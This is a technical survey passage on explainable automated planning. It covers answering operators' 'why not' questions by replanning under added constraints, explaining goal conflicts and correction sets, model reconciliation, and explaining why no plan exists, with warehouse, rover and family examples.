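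A request to delay or advance an action uses the same parts. The system requires the action to happen and permits it only after or before the chosen time. An operator might think Tom is preparing sh1 too early, since Jerry doesn't need it until much later. If the preparation is delayed by at least 8 units, the job finishes about 7.5 units late, because Tom is still at sh1 when Jerry needs to get there.

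### Actions that satisfy the request but achieve nothing

An operator asks why Tom doesn't prepare sh4. In the alternative plan, Tom drives to sh4, prepares it, drives back and continues with the original plan. This alternative takes 23.004 units, and it would still work if Tom skipped the preparation.

The operator can explain this plan in three ways. Preparing sh4 may be useful only in a plan that costs even more, it may have no use, or the planner may have failed to find its use.

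Krarup and colleagues tried to exclude such plans with an encoding that tracks cause and effect. The requested action marks every fact it makes true, and any action that relies on a marked fact can mark its own effects in turn. The plan counts only if a mark reaches a goal that other actions haven't already achieved. The encoding needs an extra copy of an action for each of that action's conditions, which makes the task considerably larger.

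With this encoding, the planner finds a 29.003-unit plan in which Tom prepares sh4, fetches p1 from sh3, puts it down on sh4, picks it up again and carries it to sh6. Each step from preparing sh4 to delivering p1 now leads to the next, because Tom can't put p1 on sh4 without preparing the shelf, and can't pick it up from there without having put it down. But the plan still works if Tom skips preparing the shelf, putting p1 down and picking it up, and keeps hold of p1 instead, so the encoding rules out a single useless action but not a group of actions that are useless together.

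To rule out groups of actions as well, the system could look for such a group in each plan, forbid one of the group's actions and plan again, until it found a plan with no such group or had tried every possibility. This could take many planning runs. Cashmore and colleagues suggested a similar search, or letting the operator add "and don't do C or D either". They suspected that no encoding could guarantee that the requested action would be essential to the plan.

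Such a guarantee isn't always desirable, either. A scientist who asks for one more photograph may want something outside the current goals. The photograph is useless by the strict test, because the rest of the plan works without it, but the scientist only wants to know whether it fits. A system therefore has to distinguish "make room for this" from "use this to get the job done".

### A bad idea or a weak search?

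When the alternative plan is worse than the original, the natural conclusion is that the operator's idea was bad. That follows only if both plans are the best of their kind. Let $c(\pi)$ and $c(\pi')$ be the costs of the original and alternative plans, and $c^*$ and $c^*_\phi$ the lowest possible costs of the original and constrained tasks. Then

$$c(\pi') - c(\pi) = \underbrace{(c^*_\phi - c^*)}_{\text{true price of the foil}} + \underbrace{(c(\pi') - c^*_\phi)}_{\text{waste in the alternative}} - \underbrace{(c(\pi) - c^*)}_{\text{waste in the original}}.$$

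The operator sees only the left-hand side. The true cost increase can't be negative, because adding a requirement never makes a better plan possible. An alternative with a lower cost therefore shows that the original plan was suboptimal. A higher cost may come from the foil itself or from a poor search the second time.

The delay example shows this on a small scale. The operator asked Tom to prepare sh1 at least 8 units later than 8.001, so Tom could have started at 16.001, but in the printed plan he starts at 17. Starting at 16.001 would make everything after it about one unit earlier, so the delay itself adds at most 6.5 units, not the 7.5 in the comparison. Jerry also prepares sh3 in that plan, although nobody uses it.

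In larger tasks, adding a constraint can improve the plan substantially. Krarup and colleagues generated random questions about plans for three standard test domains, without targeting visible weaknesses, and gave the planner the same time limit for the original and constrained versions of each task. In many of the harder tasks, the planner found a better plan for the constrained version. In one, which involved trucks and hoists stacking crates, a randomly chosen replacement cut about 85 units from a plan of 256. The added requirement apparently steered the planner away from an unpromising part of the search.

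Even arbitrary suggestions can improve a plan, so an operator's hunch is worth testing. One poor result is also not enough reason to drop an idea. If the decision matters, the system can search longer on both tasks, since giving extra time to only one would bias the comparison.

Similarly, when the planner finds no plan, one may still exist. Krarup and colleagues' planner ran out of time on about a tenth of the random questions without proving that no plan existed.

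### Chains of questions

An operator can ask about an alternative plan in the same way as about the original. Each question adds a requirement to the task that produced the plan on the screen:

$$(((\Pi \times \phi_1) \times \phi_2) \dots) \times \phi_n$$

The operator could get the same constrained task by stating all $n$ requirements at once, but rarely knows them in advance. In a later 20-person trial by Krarup and colleagues, each participant asked between one and ten questions.

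Going back to an earlier plan and adding a different requirement starts a new branch of the tree. One branch might require Tom to load p2, while another forbids Tom from entering sh1.

Chains also help with questions that the model can't express directly. Suppose an operator thinks p1 takes too long to get from sh3 to sh6. None of the seven question types can limit the time between two actions, but the operator can require the unloading to happen before 12, look at the result, require the loading to happen after 1, and continue until the gap is acceptable or no plan remains. The operator doesn't need to decide beforehand how long is too long.

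Krarup and colleagues point out that a long enough chain can single out any valid plan, since the operator could replace the actions one by one. But an operator who did this would have written the plan by hand. Some foils that sound simple are still hard to encode. "Why did you use A rather than B to achieve P?" is about A's purpose. Forbidding A everywhere is too strong, because the plan may need A for something else, and PDDL has no direct way to require that B be the action that achieves P.

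The prototype's example shows how easily a chain of questions can go wrong. After seeing Tom lift p2 and put it back, the operator objects that Tom should have taken it to its destination. The system adds the requirement that Tom unload p2 at sh1 and returns a plan with a cost of 21.505 units. It lists the actions the two plans share, the actions removed and added, and the difference in cost, 1.502 units. The system measures that difference against the original plan, not the alternative that prompted the objection.

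The new plan also omits the first request. Tom drives to sh1 at the point where the operator wanted him to load p2 instead. A plan that met both requirements would have Tom holding p2 at that moment, because a replacement leaves all earlier actions unchanged. The operator may be happy with the new plan, but cannot tell from the comparison that one of the requests is gone. An interface should list the requirements in force beside every plan.

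In the 2021 paper, Tom makes the same trips in the same order, but the plan takes 23.502 time units, two more than in the 2019 version. The difference arises because, in the 2019 plan, Tom starts preparing each of the two shelves, which takes one unit, and drives off 0.001 units later. Whether a robot may leave before the shelf is ready depends on the warehouse. If the model gets this wrong, the planner can produce a plan that relies on the error, and that plan will still pass the check against the original model.

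### Systems with continuous change

In the warehouse model, a robot is either at a shelf or on its way to one. Many real systems also have quantities that change continuously, such as a vehicle's speed or a battery's charge. Sarwar applies the method to these *hybrid systems* using PDDL+, an extension of PDDL. A PDDL+ model can include *processes*, which change numbers as time passes, and *events*, which happen automatically under certain conditions. The planner can influence processes and events only by choosing actions and when to take them.

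Timing is harder to question in these systems than the choice of action. An operator has a finite number of actions to choose from, but the planner could take an action at infinitely many moments. The system can't try them all, so it adds a constraint such as "after time 1" and lets the planner choose the moment.

Sarwar's main example is a car that has to travel at least 30 units of distance and stop within 50 units of time. An *accelerate* action raises the car's acceleration by 1 and a *decelerate* action lowers it by 1, but the acceleration must stay between −1 and 1. In the original plan, the car speeds up for one unit of time, cruises for 30 and brakes for one, so the trip takes 32 units of time.

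To find out why the car stops speeding up at time 1 and not later, Sarwar required the first *decelerate* to come after time 1. The planner chose time 2, and the trip took 18 time units. When he required it to come earlier, the trip took 41.5.

The system offers eight kinds of question, some about the plan as a whole. An operator can ask why the plan doesn't take less time or use fewer steps, why an action happens so many times, or why a certain sequence appears. To answer "why not less time?", the system sets a limit just below the current duration and plans again. Asking this repeatedly brought the car's time down from 32 units to 31.5, then to 18, and after nine improvements to 10.95, but the system found no plan on the next attempt.

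This is about as fast as the limits allow. The fastest method is to accelerate for half the time and brake for the other half. In time $T$ the car then covers $T^2/4$, so 30 units of distance take $2\sqrt{30} \approx 10.95$. The original plan took nearly three times as long as necessary, and the operator could have discovered this without knowing any mechanics by asking the same question again.

A web tool based on this work automates the repetition. It works with two planners, SMTPlan+ and ENHSP, and uses bisection to search for the best alternative the chosen planner can find. This reduces the risk of rejecting a good idea because of a weak search, provided the original plan is improved in the same way.

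Sarwar's comparisons also include the number of steps and the time spent in each process, because a plan can improve on one measure and get worse on another. But they list renamed copies of an action as different actions, and an operator shouldn't have to see those labels. One comparison shows *decelerate* removed and *decelerate1* added, although the car does the same thing in both plans.

Other requests produce answers that are too literal. When asked to avoid two *decelerate* actions in a row between the first *accelerate* and the final stop, the planner found a 16-unit plan that still has two in a row before stopping. The encoding forbids only plans in which those two actions are the entire middle section, and the planner had added other actions before them.

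A more serious problem arises when the operator asks why the car doesn't accelerate a second time instead of easing off at time 1. The correct answer is that it can't, because the first *accelerate* already brings the car to its maximum acceleration and the original model doesn't allow a second. Sarwar's constrained task omits that limit for the new action, so the comparison shows a 12-unit trip, 20 units faster than the original. A check against the original model would have rejected the plan, which is a strong argument for making the check compulsory even when the encoding looks harmless.

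When the planner finds no plan for a hybrid system, it is especially hard to know why. Planning for hybrid systems is undecidable in general, so no program can settle every case. Sarwar therefore uses a verification tool called dReach to look for a proof that no plan exists within a set number of steps, $k$. dReach loosens the numerical conditions slightly, by a chosen amount $\delta$, and checks whether the car could reach the goal in at most $k$ steps. If the car can't reach it even under the looser conditions, no plan of that length exists, though a longer one might. The operator can then stop looking for a plan of up to $k$ steps, but the proof doesn't explain why none works.

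## Answering with conflicts between goals

An alternative plan shows one way of granting a request, but sometimes the operator needs to know what they would have to give up in every plan that grants it. When there are more tasks than a plan can fit, as on the Mars rovers, each new request can displace another task.

Researchers call this situation *oversubscription planning*. The usual method gives each goal a numerical value and has the planner maximize the total, which works if someone can supply the values. *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) builds on Smith's observation that people often can't, because they only work out what they prefer by looking at sample plans. Eifler's system therefore computes which goals exclude one another and lets the operator choose, instead of asking for values.

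### Hard goals, soft goals and conflicts

An oversubscription task has *hard goals*, which every plan must reach, and *soft goals*, which the operator wants but may give up. It also limits the total amount of a resource, such as battery energy, that a plan can use. In each round the operator chooses some soft goals to enforce, and the planner treats those as hard when it produces the next sample plan.

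A *goal conflict* is a set of soft goals that no plan can reach together, although every smaller subset is reachable. The papers call it a minimal unsolvable goal subset, or MUGS. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three packages and two trucks, one of which has no fuel. With 13 units of fuel, the other truck can deliver any two packages but not all three, so the three deliveries form a conflict. With 16 units it can deliver all three, so there is no conflict.

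A single conflict answers several questions. An operator who insists on the first package must give up the second or the third, and one who insists on the first two must give up the third. A conflict between $n$ goals implies $2^n - 1$ statements of this kind, so the conflict between the three packages implies seven.

Eifler and colleagues object to answering with a single alternative plan because it may differ from the original in ways unrelated to the question. In the warehouse, for example, the plan with the delayed preparation also had Jerry prepare a shelf that nobody used. A conflict describes what all the possible alternatives have in common, so it leaves out these incidental differences.

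This generality has two drawbacks. The system must prove that no plan achieves all the conflicting goals before it can report the conflict, and a conflict can include only goals that somebody has entered. If cooking dinner means driving home through rush-hour traffic and nobody has entered a goal about traffic, the drive won't appear in the answer, but it would appear in a second plan. The two kinds of answer therefore work well together.

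### Correction sets

A *correction set* is a set of goals whose removal makes the rest reachable, but only if all of them are removed. A conflict identifies goals that can't all be reached together, without specifying which to drop.

Each can be worked out from the other. A set of goals is reachable exactly when it contains no conflict. To make the remaining goals reachable, the operator must therefore remove at least one goal from every conflict. A set that contains at least one goal from every conflict is called a *hitting set*, and the correction sets are the minimal hitting sets:

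$$\text{correction sets} = \mathrm{HIT}(\text{conflicts}), \qquad \text{conflicts} = \mathrm{HIT}(\text{correction sets}).$$

Suppose there are four goals, A to D, with the conflicts {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C, D}. Dropping A resolves the first two conflicts, and dropping any one of B, C and D then resolves the third. An operator who wants to keep A has to drop both B and C. The correction sets are therefore {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D} and {B, C}. The goals left after dropping a correction set, such as A and D after dropping {B, C}, form a *largest reachable set*, to which the operator can't add another goal.

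*IPEXCO*, by Eifler and Fouilhé, includes a sample conversation about a family's afternoon that shows why an operator might want to see all the correction sets. Three conflicts make the chosen goals unreachable, and all three include taking Grandma's groceries to her house. The user asks whether dropping that goal is enough, and the chatbot correctly confirms that it is. The conversation never mentions the four other correction sets. For example, the family could still help Grandma if they no longer required shopping to come before the parent's sports and didn't take a friend to the sports centre.

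Neither the list of conflicts nor the list of correction sets is reliably shorter. The main task in the trial by Fouilhé and colleagues had 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets.

### The answer rule

Suppose the operator is looking at a plan $\pi$ and asks why it doesn't reach certain soft goals, $Q$. Let $G_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the soft goals that the plan does reach. Eifler defines the answer as

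$$A(Q) = \min\nolimits_{\subseteq}\,\{\, C \setminus Q \;:\; C \text{ is a conflict and } C \subseteq Q \cup G_{\text{true}}(\pi) \,\}.$$

The system takes every conflict that consists only of requested goals $Q$ and goals the plan already reaches, and removes the requested goals from each one. If one of the resulting sets contains another, the system keeps only the smaller one. To get $Q$, the operator has to give up at least one goal from every remaining set.

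Fouilhé and colleagues' family wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match, but cooking and the match both fall in the evening. The only conflict is {cooking, match}. If the plan includes shopping and the match, and the parent asks why it leaves out cooking, the rule works like this:

1. The requested goal and the goals already reached are cooking, shopping and the match. They contain the conflict {cooking, match}.
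2. Removing cooking leaves {match}.
3. There is no smaller set, so the answer is that the parent would have to cancel the match.

The 2026 paper mistakenly prints the conflict as two separate sets, {cooking} and {match}, which would mean that the family could not do either activity, even without the other. The paper's correction sets, also {cooking} and {match}, are right, because dropping either goal resolves the conflict.

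Removing the larger sets makes a difference when conflicts overlap. Eifler's thesis lists ten conflicts for a rover that can photograph, X-ray or sample various places. Suppose the plan photographs and X-rays a group of craters, and a scientist asks for both an X-ray and a soil sample of a rock. Two of the ten conflicts apply. Removing the rock measurements from these conflicts leaves {crater photograph, crater X-ray} and {crater X-ray}. The crater X-ray must be dropped, which resolves both conflicts, so the system reports only the X-ray. If it also reported the larger set, the scientist might think that the photograph was at risk too.

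A programmer could easily confuse two special outcomes of the rule. If the answer contains the empty set, the requested goals conflict with each other, and giving up other goals won't help. If the answer contains no sets, the operator can have $Q$ without giving up any goal the plan achieves.

In that second case, the operator may wonder why the plan didn't already include $Q$. The planner only has to reach the hard and enforced goals, and it reaches any others by chance or because the enforced goals require them. Eifler chose not to have the planner add as many extra goals as possible, since the operator may not want them and each one could make later answers longer.

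### Finding every conflict

Eifler's exhaustive algorithm searches for the largest reachable sets and derives the conflicts from them:

1. Start in the initial state with the whole budget and an empty record.
2. Pick a state that the search has reached but not yet explored. If all the hard and soft goals hold there, stop, because there are no conflicts.
3. If only the hard goals and some of the soft goals hold, compare those soft goals with the record. Add them as a set unless a recorded set already contains them all, and delete any recorded set that the new one contains.
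4. Apply every possible action. Discard a resulting state if it exceeds the budget, if the search has already reached it at the same cost or less, or if it can't lead to a new set of goals.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no states are left. The record now holds the largest reachable sets.
6. For each recorded set, list the soft goals it lacks. These lists are the correction sets, and their minimal hitting sets are the conflicts.

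An ordinary planner can stop at the first state that satisfies its goals, but this search has to continue because another state might satisfy a different combination. It therefore relies on the last test in step 4 to rule out states. For each goal, the algorithm estimates the cost of reaching it from the current state. It discards the state if the estimate for any hard goal exceeds the remaining budget, or if a recorded set already contains every soft goal whose estimate is within that budget.

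Suppose the record holds {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, D, E}, and 3 units of the budget remain. From one state, the algorithm estimates that A, B and D are reachable within that budget. No recorded set contains all three, so the search continues from there. From another state, it estimates that only B and C are reachable. The record already contains {B, C}, so the algorithm discards the state.

The estimates must never be too high. An overestimate could make the algorithm discard the only route to some combination of goals, and the system would then report a conflict that doesn't exist. Underestimates are acceptable because they only waste time.

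Another approach tests sets of goals directly. *Systematic weakening* starts with all the soft goals and removes them one at a time until the rest are reachable, while *systematic strengthening* starts with none and adds them. Both can skip tests because every subset of a reachable set is reachable, and every superset of an unreachable set is unreachable. In the 2020 version, each test was a separate planning run. The thesis also describes a faster method, which computes a compact description of every state reachable within the budget and then checks whether any of those states satisfies the goals.

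A system can compute all the conflicts before the operator starts and then look up each answer. This makes answers almost immediate, but the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals. Alternatively, the system can wait for a question and make the goals in it, $Q$, hard goals. It then has to compare only the other soft goals, and fewer of these remain when the operator asks about more goals at once.

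### Goals about the course of the plan

So far, every goal has been a fact that holds at the end. A parent may also want never to take the children shopping, and the final state can't show whether the plan respected that, since the children may be home again by then. Eifler writes such wishes in *linear temporal logic on finite traces*, or LTLf, whose formulas describe a whole sequence of states. The parent's wish becomes

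$$\Box\,\neg\,\textit{at}(\text{kid}, \text{store}),$$

where $\Box$ means "in every state" and $\neg$ means "not". Another symbol, $\Diamond$, means "at some point", and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until".

To use the formula, the system turns it into an ordinary goal fact:

1. It translates the formula into an *automaton*, a small machine that reads the plan's states one after another. For the parent's wish, the automaton starts in a condition we can call "kept". It switches to "broken" the first time a child is at the store, and stays there.
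2. It adds the automaton's condition to the planning task. After each real action, the planner has to take a bookkeeping step that costs nothing and updates this condition.
3. It adds "the automaton ends in an accepting condition", here "kept", to the soft goals.

The algorithm can then treat the wish like any other goal. For example, if the parent had no time to drop the children off between school and the match, the algorithm might find a conflict between shopping, the match and never taking the children shopping.

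The translation must let a plan continue after it has broken the wish, because the operator is allowed to give that wish up. Eifler therefore makes sure the automaton always has a next step, even when it can no longer succeed. The translation also mustn't change which plans are possible or which other goals they reach, since that could create false conflicts.

Some wishes depend only on whether the plan ever uses certain actions, such as driving on a particular road. A flag that records when those actions are used is enough for these wishes, like the one that kept Tom from driving from sh1 to sh2. Flags are less expressive than automata, but the planner doesn't have to update an automaton after every action.

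Eifler and Fouilhé translate the wish "load package $i$ before package $j$" as $\neg\textit{in}(P_j, T)\ \mathsf{U}\ \textit{in}(P_i, T)$, meaning that package $j$ isn't in the truck until package $i$ is. The standard "until" also requires package $i$ to be in the truck at some point, so a plan that loads neither package breaks the wish, although many people would say that it respects the order. An operator who only cares about the order when both packages travel could get conflicts caused by having to load package $i$, which they never asked for. LTLf also has a "weak until", which accepts a plan that never loads package $j$, and a system should ask which meaning the operator intends.

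Most operators won't write formulas, but they can choose a template and fill in the objects. Eifler also explored learning a wish from sample plans that a person has rated as good or bad. The experiments used a hidden formula to simulate those ratings, so they don't show how consistently people would rate plans.

### Six questions about goals

Fouilhé and colleagues extended the rule from one question to six, which they collected in an interview with future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. In the table, the family has entered shopping, cooking and the match as goals. For the first two questions, the parent has enforced all three. For the others, the plan includes shopping and the match, and $Q$ is cooking.

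| Question | What the system computes | Answer for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the task unsolvable? | The conflicts among the enforced goals | Cooking clashes with the match |
| How can I make it solvable? | The correction sets of the enforced goals | Drop cooking or drop the match |
| Why doesn't the plan satisfy $Q$? | $A(Q)$ | Cooking clashes with the match |
| What happens if I enforce $Q$? | $A(Q)$, phrased as a consequence | You lose the match |
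| Can $Q$ be satisfied? | "Yes" if $A(Q)$ contains no sets, otherwise "no" | No |
| How can $Q$ be satisfied? | The correction sets that leave $Q$ alone, reduced to goals the plan reaches | Cancel the match |

The last computation is

$$H(Q) = \min\nolimits_{\subseteq}\,\{\, R \cap G_{\text{true}}(\pi) \;:\; R \text{ is a correction set and } R \cap Q = \emptyset \,\}.$$

It answers the question from the requirements list about what the operator must give up to add something.

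A "why" answer and a "how" answer can look alike on the screen but call for different decisions. In an example from Eifler's thesis, a user wants package 4 to go to the post office. The "why" answer consists of the sets {deliver package 1} and {deliver package 2, use the same truck for packages 2 and 3}, and the user has to give up at least one goal from each. The corresponding "how" answer would consist of {deliver package 1, deliver package 2} and {deliver package 1, use the same truck for packages 2 and 3}, and the user would choose one set and give up everything in it. An answer with no sets means that $Q$ requires giving up no goals if the question was "why", but that $Q$ is impossible if it was "how". An interface should explain these meanings in words and never show the sets alone.

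The plain "no" in the fifth row can also mislead, because the parent can cook if they cancel the match. Fouilhé and colleagues chose this reading because the human planners they interviewed never considered dropping a goal that the plan already reached when they gave sample answers. Even so, adding "unless you give something up" would prevent a serious misunderstanding.

The six questions come from one interview at one company, which is a narrow basis. They all concern goals, so they don't cover why a plan contains a certain action or why its actions come in a certain order, though participants in Krarup and colleagues' study often asked about both. An operator can ask about order only by first entering it as a temporal goal.

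### What would resolve the conflict

A conflict shows which goals clash, but not which resource or rule makes them clash. Two rover measurements might exclude each other because the battery is too small, because the satellite that receives the data passes too early, or both. The operator needs to know the cause, since someone may be able to recharge the battery for longer.

Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann addressed this follow-up question in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations* (2022), the basis for a chapter of Eifler's thesis. Their system loosens the limits in the task and reports the smallest changes that remove the conflict. A typical answer is that the rover could take both measurements if it had one more unit of energy. If several changes would work, such as a larger battery charge or more time to send data, the system can report each one.

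A loosened task must allow every plan that the original allowed, and each of those plans must still reach the same soft goals. Loosening a limit can therefore bring more combinations of goals within reach, but never put one out of reach. It can still create new conflicts. Suppose two measurements are each impossible, and a bigger battery makes either one possible but not both together. The two single-measurement conflicts are then replaced by a conflict between the pair. The simplest method recomputes all the conflicts for every combination of limits. Two other algorithms reuse earlier work. One starts with the tightest limits and carries the reachable goal sets over to looser ones. The other saves the points where the search stopped and continues from there when a limit is loosened. The thesis adds another approach, which turns the limits into soft goals, such as "use no more than 8 units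 of energy". The ordinary conflict algorithm then finds which limits conflict with which measurements.

The rover in Eifler's thesis can't deliver both a photograph of an icy area and a soil sample from the rock with 8 units of energy, but it can with 9 if the scientists give up the other four measurements. (The energy use listed for each action elsewhere in the thesis adds up to 10 units for these two measurements, so the figures are only an illustration.) The scientists can then weigh a longer recharge against losing one of the two measurements.

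Someone still has to decide which limits the system may loosen, and by how much. The list should be short. Crosscheck's developers recognised that users can realistically change only some limits. Each extra limit also adds combinations to compute.

### IPEXCO

IPEXCO (Iterative Planning with Explanations of Conflicts) is a web platform that combines these methods. The user uploads a planning task in PDDL. The actions and starting state then stay fixed, but the user can remove goals at any time or add new ones by choosing a template or describing the goal in ordinary language.

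Each round begins with the goals the user has chosen to enforce. If a plan exists, IPEXCO shows it and lists the goals it reaches and those it misses. The user can click a missed goal to ask about it. If no plan exists, the user can ask why, or how to make the goals reachable. The user then selects goals for the next round, starting from scratch or from any earlier round. An overview shows which rounds produced a plan, so the user can return to a promising combination of goals.

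The planner and the program that computes explanations run as separate services, each with its own job queue. Both build on Fast Downward, a widely used open-source planner. A team could add services that use other planners or compute other kinds of explanation. IPEXCO saves time by reusing the conflicts and correction sets from earlier questions whenever they also answer a new one.

IPEXCO also has a mode for user trials, in which every participant works with the same goals and the system computes all the conflicts and correction sets beforehand. Participants get quick answers but can't add their own goals. In ordinary use, users can add goals, but a question about a new goal may have to wait for a new computation.

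## Explaining why the alternative is worse or impossible

Suppose an operator asks why a delivery uses truck 1 rather than truck 2. The system plans again with truck 2 required and shows both plans, which take 40 minutes with truck 1 and 55 with truck 2. The operator can see that truck 2 takes a longer road, but not that it is too heavy for the bridge on the shorter one. Neither plan shows the weight limit because both obey it.

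The reason an alternative is worse or impossible is somewhere in the planner's model, among many irrelevant facts. A system can look for it among the facts the operator doesn't know. It can also remove facts from the task and check which removal makes the alternative possible or no longer worse.

### Telling people what they don't know

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. Its plan is to pick up a block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the risk will think tucking the arm is a waste of time.

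*Model reconciliation* means giving the person facts from the planner's model until the plan is optimal in their own model too. Let $c(\pi, \Pi)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $\Pi$, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and let $c^*(\Pi)$ be the lowest possible cost in that model. The best explanation is the smallest set of corrections $E$ to the person's model $\Pi^H$ for which

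$$c(\pi, \Pi^H + E) = c^*(\Pi^H + E).$$

The person's model of Fetch differs from the planner's in three ways:

1. Driving requires a tucked arm.
2. Driving requires a lowered torso.
3. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The search starts from the person's model and corrects one fact at a time. After each correction, it checks whether any plan is better than the robot's. Fact 1 is enough by itself, because no plan can then skip the tuck. Fact 2 alone makes the robot's plan look impossible, because the person thinks the torso is still up after the tuck. With fact 3 alone, the tuck still looks pointless. The answer is therefore that driving requires a tucked arm. If no single fact worked, the search would try pairs, then larger sets, which can take a long time because each check requires solving a planning problem.

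The smallest explanation can stop working when the operator learns more. If fact 1 from the system makes the plan look possible, and a colleague then tells the operator fact 2, the plan looks impossible again until the operator learns fact 3. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further correction can undo it. In this example, facts 1 and 3 together form a monotonic explanation. The longer explanation is probably worth giving to an operator who will ask several questions in a row.

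A system could avoid the search by listing every difference between the two models, but the list may be very long. Listing only the differences that concern actions in the plan is also easy, but it can omit the difference that matters. For example, if the person believes in a shortcut that doesn't exist, the false belief concerns an action that isn't in the plan.

Reconciliation always moves the person's model towards the planner's, even when the person is right. For example, the warehouse operator knows that a shelf only has room for one pallet. If the planner's model is wrong about this, reconciliation would present the error as a correction. This can still be useful, because the operator sees the wrong fact and can ask someone to fix the planner's model.

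### RADAR-X

Chakraborti and colleagues' explanation justifies a plan against every possible alternative, but an operator often has a particular one in mind. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that lets the operator specify only part of that alternative. The operator lists some actions, and their order if it matters, and the planner may add any others that are needed.

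In their example, a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, has to put out a small fire and wants to send small engines, send big engines, post on social media and address the media in person. The chief doesn't know that, in the planner's model, sending the small engines rules out sending the big ones, or that posting on social media rules out addressing the media in person because they will already have picked up the news.

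RADAR-X adds the foil $\phi$ to the chief's model as a requirement. It then looks for the smallest set of facts $E$ that leaves the constrained task $(\Pi^H + E) \times \phi$ with no plan. Here, the single fact that the post rules out the address is enough, and finding it took about 51 seconds.

The answer is correct, but it doesn't mention the engines. If the chief drops the post and asks again, the new request will fail too. One obstacle is enough to explain why the foil fails, but someone trying to repair the foil needs to know about all of them.

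RADAR-X also treats the foil as evidence of what the chief wants, and can suggest a revised plan in three ways:

- It can find the plan closest to the foil. For each requested action, the planner either performs the action or pays a large penalty for skipping it. In the example, the planner kept the small engines and the address, though the chief might have cared more about the big engines and the post.
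- It can show which requested actions clash, here the two types of engine and the two ways of informing the media, and let the chief choose from each pair.
- It can list the largest combinations that work, of which there are four here, and let the chief pick one.

The last two options apply the methods for finding goal conflicts to the actions in the foil, and each took about 30 seconds. The chief would have learned about the engines straight away if the clashes had been shown with the explanation.

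Valmeekam and colleagues tested the explanations on 35 students who hadn't been told two facts about a delivery task. Thirty-two asked for an explanation. Of these, 20 asked why the system had chosen its plan over all others and received both facts at once. The other 12 asked why it hadn't chosen their own plan and received one fact, then the second if they asked for more. Of the students who got the facts one at a time, 83% found the plan acceptable, compared with 42% of those who got both together. This suggests that short answers with follow-ups work better, but the students chose which question to ask, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Accepting a plan also doesn't prove that someone understands it.

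### When the system doesn't know what the person believes

The most serious objection to model reconciliation is that the system rarely has the person's model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the system would have to learn this model, but assume in their paper that it is available. RADAR-X makes the same assumption.

Experiments can get around the problem by giving people a known misunderstanding. In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) taught 200 participants a faulty version of a delivery task and excluded 30 who couldn't make a valid plan with it. They then explained the faults with either text alone or a visual display. Among the 169 participants in the final analysis, those who saw the display answered 5.4 of 7 comprehension questions correctly, compared with 4.8 for text, but weren't significantly better at correcting their plans. A real operator's misunderstandings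 aren't known in advance, so the system needs another way to find them.

One option is to prepare for several possible models of the person's knowledge at once. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a search for one explanation that works regardless of which uncertain facts the person knows. The search can use the strictest and the most permissive of the possible models instead of checking every combination. If the plan works in the strictest model and no better plan exists in the most permissive one, the plan is optimal in all of them. Such an explanation always exists, since the system could list every difference. But the less the system knows about the person, the more it may tell them what they already know.

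The foil is also evidence of what the operator believes. A chief who asks for both types of engine probably doesn't know that one rules out the other. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) cites earlier work that estimates a person's model from their foils. This requires no extra work from the operator, who has already supplied the foil.

The system can also ask the person for feedback. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), it proposes an explanation, the person evaluates it, and the two continue in rounds. The method assumes that both sides use the same names for facts, tell the truth and communicate perfectly. Perfect communication seems the least realistic assumption, because people often can't say exactly which of their beliefs makes a plan look wrong.

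*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) turns the exchange into an argument, where the person can challenge a claim and hear the reasons for it. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* uses such exchanges to build up an estimate of what the person believes. An operator then only has to object to the parts of the answer they find unconvincing, rather than describe their whole understanding of the task.

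### Explaining why no plan exists

When a request is impossible, there is no second plan to compare. In *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (2019), Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues instead explain the failure by naming an unreachable *sub-goal*, which is something every solution would have to achieve along the way.

An impossible task has no plans from which to collect sub-goals, so the method uses simplified versions of the task. Removing a fact also removes every condition that mentions it. Any plan for the full task therefore still works in the simplified one, and if the simplified task has no plan, neither does the full task. The method has three steps:

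1. Remove all the facts the person might not know, so that the task has a plan. Then look for the smallest set of facts that makes it impossible again when restored.
2. Go back to a slightly simpler version that still has a plan, and list the sub-goals that every plan for it must reach, in order.
3. Restore the missing fact and test the sub-goals in that order. Report the first one that the planner can't reach after the earlier ones.

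In Sreedharan and colleagues' example, a rover has to collect a rock sample and a soil sample and return to its starting point, but it reports that this is impossible. The operator asks why it doesn't take the rock from point P4 and the soil from point P7. The operator might not know which routes are passable, which rovers can sample rock or soil, or which have storage. The system finds that only the routes matter, because the ground on the way to P4 is too rough for the rover to cross.

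The method needs only a list of facts the person might not know, rather than a complete model of the person. It assumes that any errors in their understanding come from missing facts.

The same method could add a reason to the warehouse system's "no plan exists" message, which appeared when both robots were holding pallets. A plan exists if the model leaves out whether a robot's hands are free. When the model includes that fact again, the robots can't reach the sub-goal of making sh6 ready for p1.

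Sreedharan and colleagues also asked people which explanations they preferred. In one comparison, 37 of 39 people chose an answer that named the sub-goal, with or without one failed attempt, over a list of three failed attempts. In another, about three quarters of 60 people wanted the sub-goal in the answer, and 44% wanted both the sub-goal and a failed attempt. An interface could therefore show the sub-goal first and offer a failed attempt on request.

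The explanations aren't always short, because simplification hardly helps when a failure depends on nearly everything in the model. The researchers measured an explanation's size by counting the places in the model where the relevant facts appeared. The explanation covered an average of 6 places out of about 44 for a set of satellite tasks, but 843 out of 881 for one set of tasks from a competition on unsolvable planning.

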